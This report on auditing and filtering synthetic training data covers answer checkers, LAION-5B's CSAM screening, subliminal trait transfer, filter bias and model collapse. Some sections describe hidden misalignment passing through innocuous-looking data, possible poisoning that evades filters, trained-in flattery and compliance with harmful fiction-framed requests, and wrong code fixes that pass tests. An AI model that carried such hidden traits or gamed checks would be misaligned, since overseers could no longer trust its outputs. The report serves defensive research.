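The main drawback is that someone has to solve the problem first or find a source document that settles it. The reference can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so some of their references may contain bad reasoning.

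### When the checker is wrong

The simplest way to use an answer key is to have a program compare it with the model's answer. Such a program rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one because of how it is written. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives examples where the answers are in different units, and *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a checker that rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put its answer in a box, as models usually do.

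According to Gupta and Joshi's review, rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. At least 99% of the mathematics answers they accepted were correct. Papers on these checkers often use "recall" for the share of correct answers accepted, so a recall of 0.86 is a false-alarm rate of 14% in this report. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

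A language model used to compare the answers can accept wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Models can also accept answers with no content. When the answers were only single symbols or stock openings, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. This matters even if nobody is trying to fool the model, because pipelines sometimes produce empty or cut-off answers.

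A developer can test an answer checker without any expert labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes rewriting a reference answer without changing its meaning, such as 1/2 as 0.5, and seeing whether the checker still accepts it. Every rejection is an error. Rewrites that do change the meaning reveal wrong acceptances. Gupta and Joshi report that in one audit of this kind, four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. The test covers only the kinds of rewriting someone has thought of, but it takes little enough work to run before every audit.

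Test suites for code more often err by accepting bad items, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems, each with tests that a fix must pass. An automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5% of a sample of these problems. The attacker was searching for such fixes, so a typical wrong fix is less likely to pass.

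Adding tests helps, but the new tests can be wrong too. When a language model wrote extra tests to cover what the existing ones missed, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct fix. On a set of simpler programming tasks, 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected had passed the original tests, but on inspection only about half of these programs were wrong.

Formal proofs are the strictest of these checks. Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies that each step follows, so a proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. But that statement may not express the intended problem. For example, a theorem about every even prime greater than 2 is easy to prove because no such numbers exist. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks, including empty statements like this one and statements that nobody could prove. Only 398 of the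 faults had been confirmed mechanically.

Answer keys are often wrong too. According to the review, 11% of the solutions in one well-known programming benchmark are faulty, as are about 20% of a large set of labels on mathematical steps and 62% of a sample of database questions. A key written by a related model may also share the pipeline's errors.

People checking samples should therefore concentrate on the answers that a rule-based answer checker rejected and the programs that a test suite accepted.

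Many items have no answer key or test, and for these the best check is often an expert who hasn't seen the critic's verdict. But experts are slow and expensive, they can share a mistaken convention, and they help little when bad items are extremely rare.

### LAION-5B and the lists of known images

In March 2022, the nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The law did not allow the researchers to look at the images they were searching for.

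LAION had screened the data before release, mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. According to *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the team used CLIP to drop images that didn't match their captions, which removed about 90% of the candidates. It then used CLIP to filter out illegal material "to the possible extent".

LAION (2023) pointed to its announcement of an earlier, smaller dataset for the details of that second step. The announcement, *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021), describes how CLIP compared each image with a list of categories, some of them sexual. If either of the two closest categories was sexual, the team looked for signs that the image involved children. It dropped the image if the caption contained words related to children or if CLIP matched the image to a category related to them.

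LAION also trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image was unsafe. It was right on 96% of 3,000 test images, but LAION used it only to tag images so that users could remove them.

An early hand check suggested that the screening was weak. Schuhmann's team examined 3,456 items from the smaller dataset and found 12 sexual images. The automatic tags had caught 4 of them, a recall of 33% (95% interval 14% to 61%). The announcement treated this as unimportant because such images made up less than 1% of the data.

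In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) checked training data against child protection organisations' databases of hashes, which are short codes computed from images they have already identified. Comparing hashes can find a known image without anyone viewing it. Thiel used PhotoDNA, whose hashes still match after small changes to an image, along with exact hashes, classifiers and a search for images similar to those already found. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such material, checked the matches. The study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

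Even if all 3,226 were real, they would make up about one link in 1.8 million. By the rule of three, people would have to check over 5 million random links for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking against a list of known items is the only practical way to find material this rare, but it can't find an image that nobody has reported.

The audit also depended partly on the system it was auditing. When choosing links to send to PhotoDNA, Thiel concentrated on those that LAION's own classifier had tagged as unsafe, so anything the classifier missed was less likely to be checked. The Stanford report describes its count as a significant undercount, partly because such classifiers have limited accuracy, the databases are incomplete, and some images had since gone offline.

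LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It then obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel. It compared these with the hashes it had computed for its images in early 2023. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links as a result, including Stanford's 1,008. It also removed tens of millions of other links so that the removals would not show anyone where the illegal images were. It released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

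LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. That is reasonable for images on the lists, but the true total could be higher. The Canadian centre's 14 million hashes matched only 1,129 links, about half the total for all the lists, so even a very large list can miss a lot. LAION also matched images by exact hash, which fails if someone has resized or otherwise altered the image.

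LAION's classifier had rated most of the matching images as very likely to be unsafe. This is partly explained by Thiel's search, which started from the classifier's tags. But the ratings also suggest that LAION could have removed much of this material in 2022 by acting on them. LAION has since concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough to remove such material, and recommends that anyone collecting web images also use the hash lists.

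### Correct items in the wrong proportions

A dataset can have serious faults even if every item in it is correct. It may leave out a topic or contain far too much of one kind of problem. A critic that checks one item at a time can't detect these faults and may even cause them.

The self-check in Tang and colleagues' study, for example, kept 91.8% of the items from a set of grade-school mathematics problems but only 27.1% of those from mathematics olympiads. If the two kinds had started out equally common, the grade-school problems would have made up 77% of what remained. Some of the olympiad critiques it removed were presumably bad, but the filter also removes good ones if the model can't follow them. Another verifier in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

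An auditor can find this kind of skew by counting items by topic, difficulty, language and source before and after each filter. Counting takes little effort, but it can't reveal a topic that was missing from the start. To find missing topics, the auditor needs an outside list of what the data should cover, such as a syllabus or a record of what users ask. The data may also be skewed in a property that nobody thought to count.

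### A preference hidden in numbers

In a stranger fault of this kind, a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) reported this finding in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They first released the work in July 2025 as *Subliminal Learning*, their name for the effect.

In the main experiment, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers and basic punctuation, and kept 10,000 sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on these sequences, with no instruction about owls. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students trained on numbers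 from a model without the owl instruction showed no comparable change.

Harmful traits passed through in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model behave badly in other ways too, and had it write solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded 56% of the solutions, keeping only those that had the right answer and that a GPT-4.1 judge rated harmless. A student model trained on the remaining solutions gave harmful or hostile answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved models. Some of its answers recommended murder. When the training data was number sequences instead, the rate was about 10%, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

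The researchers found no hidden message that the filters had missed. They read samples themselves, had a model look for references to the trait, and put the data in a model's prompt instead of training on it. None of these methods revealed the trait. A critic that reads the data would probably also miss it, even if the critic is a copy of the student.

The effect appeared reliably only when the teacher (the model that wrote the data) and the student came from the same base model. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and reportedly began from the same parameters.

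Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. A simple case shows how it works. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change to the teacher's parameters that gave it the trait, and let $J$ describe how small changes to the parameters affect a model's outputs on the training data. If the student starts with the teacher's original parameters, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta_T$. One small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, so

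$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or in rare cases at right angles to it, whatever the data is about. The argument does not hold if the two models start from different parameters, because their outputs then differ for many other reasons.

More recent experiments suggest that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used the small open Pythia models, which come in versions that differ in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They trained many students with various settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

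| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Most of the effects between unrelated models were tiny, but the largest was 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, but it tested only three animals and could easily have missed effects as small and irregular as those in the table. An auditor who uses a student unrelated to the generator greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

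Tang, Anand and Paulo also found one way that the numbers carry the preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies, which destroyed any pattern within a sequence. The Pythia models still showed 40% to 92% of the effect, but a set of OLMo models showed only 5% to 36%. So at least part of the signal is a slight excess of some numbers across the whole dataset, which nobody could see in one sequence.

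A critic can introduce the trait itself, as well as fail to notice it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, using scores from a judge model with a hidden preference. The student picked up the preference through the scores alone. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model, which is another reason not to use a relative of the student as the critic.

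Deliberate tampering can also survive content filters, since an attacker can choose items that each look harmless.

### Testing what a model learns

The most direct way to find such faults is to train a model on the data, train a second one on comparable data from another source, and compare how they behave. This takes at least two training runs, though they can be small, like the MiniCPM4 team's trials of candidate data. For subliminal traits, the test model has to start from the same base as the model the developer plans to train, or the trait may not appear.

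This test finds only the behaviour that someone thinks to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, with preferences for 30 colours, a student sometimes picked up a related colour more strongly than the one its teacher preferred. A test for the teacher's exact preference could therefore understate the problem or miss it.

Some newer methods look for clues in the data itself. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents one that identified and blocked subliminal traits without harming the student's performance on the task it was learning. The paper tests the method on eight new tasks in which an animal preference had passed through both a keyword filter and a GPT-4.1 check.

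Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, published *Predictive Data Debugging* in June 2026. The paper describes a method for predicting what a model will learn from a preference dataset before training begins. Each item in such a dataset has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. Goodfire runs the data through a model whose internal activity it can partly translate into concepts, and uses those concepts to predict which kinds of behaviour training will strengthen or weaken. The company reports that its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what models learned. The method can also trace each prediction back to the items responsible.

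Goodfire applied this to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for the OLMo models, and found that training on it made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Part of the cause was a group of items that presented such requests as fiction, in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Correcting for these items kept most of the benefit of training without weakening the refusals.

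Another group of training examples taught the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire's ordinary tests had shown almost no overall change in flattery because the increase was limited to such questions. The most unexpected group rewarded detailed stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which people would be unlikely to think of testing for.

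Training on Dolci also made models invent web links, especially when users asked about sensitive topics. Goodfire's corrections only partly reduced this, and they didn't fully remove the flattery about physics.

Goodfire tested the method by adding mentions of goblins to some of the preferred answers. A model trained on this data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, including in unrelated contexts. Goodfire then used the method to find the cause and remove the effect. Because Goodfire sells a product based on this work, a test by outsiders using faults unknown to the company would be more convincing. The goblins were also visible in the text, so finding them doesn't show that the method would find a love of owls in a list of numbers.

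## What filtering does to the model trained on the result

The 400 bad items that the critic accepts in the 10,000-item example could do a lot of harm if they all teach the same false rule, but they might do little if their errors are unrelated, because training can average out unrelated mistakes. A filter also changes the model by removing good items, and both effects can build up when a developer filters and retrains repeatedly.

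### How many errors a model can tolerate

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when training on filtered synthetic data succeeds. Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. A generator answers each question, and a critic decides which answers to keep. Suppose the critic keeps a share $a$ of the correct items and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

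$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+b/a}$$

This limit is the generator error rate above which wrong items outnumber correct ones in the filtered data. If the generator's error rate is $p$, and the filter keeps a fraction $a$ of correct items and $b$ of wrong ones, the filtered data contains correct and wrong items in proportion to $(1-p)a$ and $pb$. The two are equal when $p = a/(a+b)$. The trained model always gives the best possible answer below this limit and learns the exact opposite of the truth above it. The limit is 50% with no filter, since $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 100% with a perfect critic, since $b$ is zero.

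The critic in the 10,000-item example keeps 95% of the good items and 40% of the bad ones, so the limit is 1/(1 + 0.40/0.95), or about 70%. The pipeline's error rate is only 10%, so in theory the data would be good enough even without a critic.

But $a$ and $b$ are averages over the whole dataset, so they can obscure the critic's failure on a particular topic. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 items are about one topic, the pipeline gets 80% of them wrong, and the critic accepts everything on that topic.

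| | Items | Bad items | Accepted | Bad items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot topic | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 600 | 8,450 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,950 | 400 (4.5%) |

The totals are the same as in the original example. Within the blind-spot topic, however, the error rate is 80%, above the 50% limit, so the model learns the wrong rule. This is only an illustration, because Feng and colleagues don't apply their limit to separate topics. On a test with the same mix of topics, the model would be right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the pipeline, but accuracy on the blind-spot topic would fall from 20% to zero.

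With more than two possible answers, the limit may be less strict. If the wrong answers all differ from one another, the right one can still be the most common, even when most answers are wrong. An inherited blind spot tends to produce the same wrong answer every time, so the right answer loses this advantage.

### Better data than the model can recognise

Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a small model that calculates eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarises a grid of other numbers. They trained this model, the generator, on 200,000 examples and counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true values. The generator was right 20.2% of the time. When it proposed 50 answers to each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the answer it ranked highest was right only 19.2% of the time. A good critic could therefore select much better data from the generator's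 answers than the generator could.

They then trained new models on the generator's answers. With no filter, a new model did worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from. With a perfect critic, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried imperfect critics that kept every right answer and some of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator when $p^*$ reached about 0.65, so the critic had to reject only a little under half of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe this threshold as close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts, although the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%.

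Filtered data can still harm a model that is better than the generator. In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers took a model that was right 93% of the time under a looser 2% tolerance and trained it further on a million of the weaker generator's answers. Its accuracy fell to between 76% and 87%, depending on how they had selected the answers.

More filtered data isn't always better. In simulations with one of the weaker critics, about 10,000 filtered examples gave better results than a larger number. A likely reason is that extra data averages out random errors but reinforces the critic's consistent ones.

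The most surprising result came from a test on news summaries. The researchers trained Llama-2, an open model from Meta, on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. Llama-2 then summarised all the articles, and different critics chose summaries for training a new copy of it. The newer Llama-3 wrote better summaries by the test's measure, but when it was the critic, its selections were about as useful as random ones. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, the new model did better than the original.

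Each critic kept the summaries it found most predictable and did not look for false statements, so this result need not contradict the usual advice against letting a model check its own work. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy for another Llama-2 to learn from. Many of the articles were also ones the original model had not trained on. The result shows that a model's skill at a task is a poor guide to its value as a critic. It doesn't show that Llama-2 can find its own factual errors, because the measure of success was how many words a summary shared with the professional one.

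The researchers' estimates of $p^*$ ranked the critics correctly. A developer can calculate $p^*$ before training anything, using only the critic's false-alarm rate, which is $1 - a$, and its miss rate, which is $b$. The developer should calculate it for each important topic as well as for the whole dataset.

### When a perfect critic is too strict

Even a critic that makes no mistakes can do harm if it rejects too much. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied a simple model that predicts a number from several inputs. The model generates new examples with some random variation, and the critic accepts a prediction only if it is within a set distance of the truth.

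Making the critic stricter sometimes reduced the retrained model's error at first and then increased it. This happened when retraining changed only some of the model's parameters, as in many training methods that need fewer resources. A stricter critic leaves fewer examples to learn from, and those examples can become less representative. If the model's errors are large compared with the random variation in its output, the critic mostly accepts examples that the model already handles well.

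The same thing can happen with exam questions. A perfect critic keeps mostly solutions to problems the model can already solve, so retraining on them teaches the model little about the other problems.

Sheen and Zhou also found that some random variation in the generated answers can help, because the critic can then accept an answer that is better than the model's usual one. Too much variation made the results worse. A developer may therefore benefit more from a strict critic by sampling several answers to each hard problem instead of one.

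### How DALL·E 2's filters removed women

A filter's false alarms can change what a model learns if they affect some kinds of items more than others. An early example comes from DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

OpenAI trained a classifier for each category, starting from a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images the classifier had flagged. To reduce misses, the team found known bad images that the classifier tended to accept, searched the dataset for similar images, and had people label those too. The team set the filters to catch as many bad images as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about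 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

To see what the filters had done, the team trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less violent and sexual content, as intended. But when given the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men, while the unfiltered model had produced more images of men than of women.

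The captions showed a similar imbalance. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased themselves. The word count can't distinguish between these explanations, but it took only a few minutes and revealed a problem that checking individual images would have missed.

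OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that was half cats and half dogs. The remaining images are two-thirds cats, and counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

To do this without listing every affected category, the team trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the original or the filtered dataset. Each image $x$ in the filtered dataset then got the weight

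$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{original} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the original dataset, its weight was 0.8/0.2, or 4. The team deliberately used a simple classifier so that it would detect broad categories, such as pictures of women, that the filter had made less common. A classifier powerful enough to reproduce the filter exactly would have given every remaining image the same weight, because the filter had treated them all alike.

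With the new weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% in either direction. OpenAI also reports that, on the biased examples it had found, the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

Reweighting can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed completely, and the images that remain may not resemble the ones they stand in for. If a filter removes every photograph of a woman at the beach, giving more weight to photographs of women in offices makes up for the lost number of women, but the dataset still has no photographs of women at the beach. Reweighting also requires at least a sample of the original data, so a developer who keeps only the filtered dataset can't reweight it later.

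According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images for this next version and added narrower ones for the most important categories, such as graphic sexual content. This gave the company more training data and reduced the model's bias against producing images of women.

### Dialects and groups that text filters remove

Text filters can have similar effects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training datasets for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. They found it in about 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a share about 200 times smaller. A low figure is unsurprising for FineWeb-Edu because it selects for school-style writing.

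The researchers tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in the variety of English associated with white Americans.

The exact figures are uncertain because they rely on a classifier trained on tweets to identify the dialect. When native speakers checked samples of the texts it selected from another dataset, C4, they found recognisable features of the dialect in only 23% of those it was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of musicians. Some of the filters may therefore have rejected junk pages more than the dialect.

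C4 also gives more direct evidence, because it exists both with and without a filter that removes any page containing a word on a block list. The filtered version had fewer documents with each grammatical feature that Deas and colleagues measured. Sentences that leave out "is", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards. Giving extra weight to the remaining documents would restore the amount of dialect text but not its original mix of features.

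The native speakers judged that many of the texts the block list removed were unsuitable for a language model or reinforced stereotypes. But the filter also removed good text, and over a quarter of the dialect texts it kept were unsuitable.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of mentions of transgender people (3.5%) than of cisgender people (5.7%).

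These percentages are high because the researchers included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which filter flagged which sentences, but not how often the filters remove a typical sentence about a transgender person.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged, such as a sentence explaining how to examine a wart. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of unnecessary removals in ordinary use could be lower. Two reviewers' judgments are also weak evidence of what the people mentioned in the text would want.

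A developer can measure the effect on a group by comparing false-alarm rates across groups. If a dialect makes up 1% of a dataset and a filter removes 60% of the dialect text but only 10% of everything else, the dialect's share falls to about 0.45%. A developer who checked only the overall removal rate, 10.5%, would miss the problem.

The text that a filter removes may also be useful for general training. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered web text worked better than filtered versions when they had enough computing power. A model can train on only part of the web when computing power is limited, so it makes sense to choose the best part. More computing power lets the model learn from a larger variety of text, and discarding most of that text then does more harm.

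### Model collapse

Developers often repeat the process. A model generates data, a critic filters it, and a new model learns from the result and generates the next batch. Without a filter or fresh data, this repetition can lead to *model collapse*, in which each new model's output is less varied or less accurate than the previous model's.

Chance alone can remove a rare kind of example from the training data. If a model produces 100 examples and a rare kind makes up 1% of its output, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 100 is of that kind. When that happens, a new model trained only on those examples has no way to learn about that kind, and neither do the models that follow.

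*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier proofs about a simple model that learns only the average and spread of a set of numbers. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. If developers keep the original data and add each new batch to it, the spread settles at a fraction of its original size, about 98% for batches of 100. Keeping the old data therefore prevents this kind of collapse almost completely, as long as nobody filters the new batches.

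### Converging on what the critic believes

Filtering can prevent collapse and even improve a model, but it also pulls the model toward what the critic treats as correct. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* for a model that predicts a number from several inputs. The critic has an estimate of the right formula and accepts examples that fit it closely enough.

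The model's examples are scattered around its own estimate, and the critic accepts the ones nearest to the critic's. The average accepted example is therefore closer to the critic's estimate than the model was, and the next model learns from those examples. Write $\theta_k$ for the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and $\theta_c$ for the critic's. Yi and colleagues showed that

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{noise}$$

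where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise comes from having a limited number of examples, and it disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing from round to round. The truth doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Suppose the true value is 0, the critic's estimate is 0.5, and the model's estimate starts at −1. If the gap between the two estimates shrinks to 0.7 of its size each round, the model's estimate changes as follows.

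| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the critic's belief | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.55 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Many | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The model is almost exactly right after three rounds and then gets steadily worse. A developer who saw only the critic's verdicts would think the model was improving in every round, because it keeps getting closer to what the critic accepts.

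The final model is still better than the first, since it ends up 0.5 from the truth after starting 1.0 away. If it had started at −0.2, it would have ended up further from the truth than it began. So over many rounds, the process helps only if the critic's belief is more accurate than the original model.

A stricter critic gets the model to the same endpoint faster. If the gap to that endpoint shrank to 0.4 of its size each round, the model would reach −0.10 after one round and 0.26 after two. With a strict critic, there is therefore less time to notice that the improvement has ended.

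Some critics reject errors in only one direction. For example, a critic might reject answers that are too short but never ones that are too long. Yi and colleagues proved for a simple case that the model's estimate then never settles and eventually passes any limit. In practice, something other than the critic would stop the answers from growing forever.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) similarly concludes that AI agents trained on filtered records of their work still collapse, but toward the output the critic prefers.

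### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested their theory on handwritten digits, using a small image generator trained on 500 real images. The critic was a classifier trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, and the strongest version had learned from 60,000 real images. In each round, the researchers kept the 10% of images of each digit that the critic found most realistic. Without separate selection for each digit, the ones that were easiest to draw would have dominated the selected images.

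After 40 rounds, the generator produced sharp, realistic digits. It scored 21.17 on FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without the critic, the images deteriorated badly. With weaker critics, trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

The critic helped because it had been trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, and its selections passed on some of that extra information. When the generator had already been trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the generator's score, because the critic had little information to add.

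In a longer version of the experiment, the researchers also measured the generator's loss on real digits it had not seen, where lower is again better. The loss fell for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then rose to about 111 by round 50, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. FID kept improving in later rounds even as the loss rose, so the digits looked sharper while the generator became a poorer model of how people write them. A developer who tracked only the appearance of the images would have run too many rounds.

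The researchers then tried news summaries, using the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In each round, they kept the top eighth of the model's summaries and trained on those. Over 15 rounds, the results improved and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain.

This is encouraging, but the critic scored each summary by its overlap with the true, human-written one instead of relying on what a model had learned. Most developers generate synthetic data because they have no such reference answers. The researchers also used the same kind of score to measure success. The experiment shows that a model can keep learning from a reliable reference for several rounds, but it didn't test a critic that accepts false statements.

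### How a narrow critic reduces variety

Keeping old data doesn't prevent collapse if the critic selects only a narrow range of examples. Qiao and colleagues considered a hospital or bank with only a small, unrepresentative set of real records to compare synthetic data with. They modelled its critic as always keeping the examples closest to a fixed target.

They proved that the spread of the data then shrinks to zero even if the developer never deletes anything. Each new batch is narrower than the existing data, and the original records become a smaller and smaller share of the total. If each batch were as large as the original dataset, the original records would make up 1% of the total after 99 rounds. The decline follows a power law, so the spread falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If the exponent were 0.5, the spread would halve each time the number of rounds quadrupled.

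Their experiments with image generators gave mixed results. They divided real images unevenly among ten parties and used these as references for selecting synthetic images. The table gives a measure of variety after ten rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Image researchers call it recall, but it is not the same as a critic's recall.)

| How the images were selected | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
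|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the centre of a skewed reference set | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Using references from several parties | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The narrow critic reduced variety compared with random selection on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts, but increased it on the other two sets. Real images vary in more complicated ways than the numbers in the theorem, and ten rounds may be too few for the long-run effect to appear. Combining references from several parties was better on all three sets. The method doesn't require the parties to share their raw data, which matters for hospitals and banks.

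The same reasoning applies to a single company with a narrow quality classifier. If the classifier keeps only text that resembles textbook explanations, each generation of synthetic data will contain more such text, even if every explanation is correct.

### Errors that grow as flags fall

Training on a critic's choices also makes the critic's score less informative, because the model learns to produce whatever the critic accepts. A similar problem arose with DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which gave a critic higher ratings after the team had trained the critic to get them.

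A simple calculation shows how accepted errors can build up. Suppose 90% of a model's output is good, 5% contains errors that the critic flags 90% of the time, and 5% contains errors that it never flags. The critic also flags 5% of the good items. The developer trains a new model on the items that were not flagged, and the new model produces each kind of item as often as it saw it in training.

| Rounds completed | Errors the critic usually catches | Errors the critic accepts | All errors | Items flagged |
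|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.8% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 4.3% |

The error rate falls for two rounds and then rises, passing its original level after about 14 rounds. The share of items the critic flags falls throughout, so its reports show continued improvement. The errors it accepts become a larger share of the data because it removes a few good items each round but never removes any of those errors. The effect is negligible in a single round.

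Real models don't copy the proportions in their training data exactly. The growth in hidden errors would be slower if the critic raised fewer false alarms, and it would stop if the critic flagged good items and hidden errors at the same rate. The calculation requires only that the critic accept hidden errors slightly more often than good items, whether or not it does so deliberately.

The outcome is even harder to predict if the developer also retrains the critic on data it has accepted. Yi and colleagues' proof assumes that the critic stays the same. If it changes too, the model and the critic can move toward each other without either getting closer to the truth.

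In the earlier example, the critic started at 0.5 and the truth was 0. Suppose the critic also moves a fifth of the way toward the new model after each round. If the model starts at −1, the two eventually converge at about 0.02, close to the truth. If the model starts at 1, they converge at about 0.66, further from the truth than the critic was at the start. They end up agreeing completely in both cases, so the developer can't tell from their agreement which case applies.

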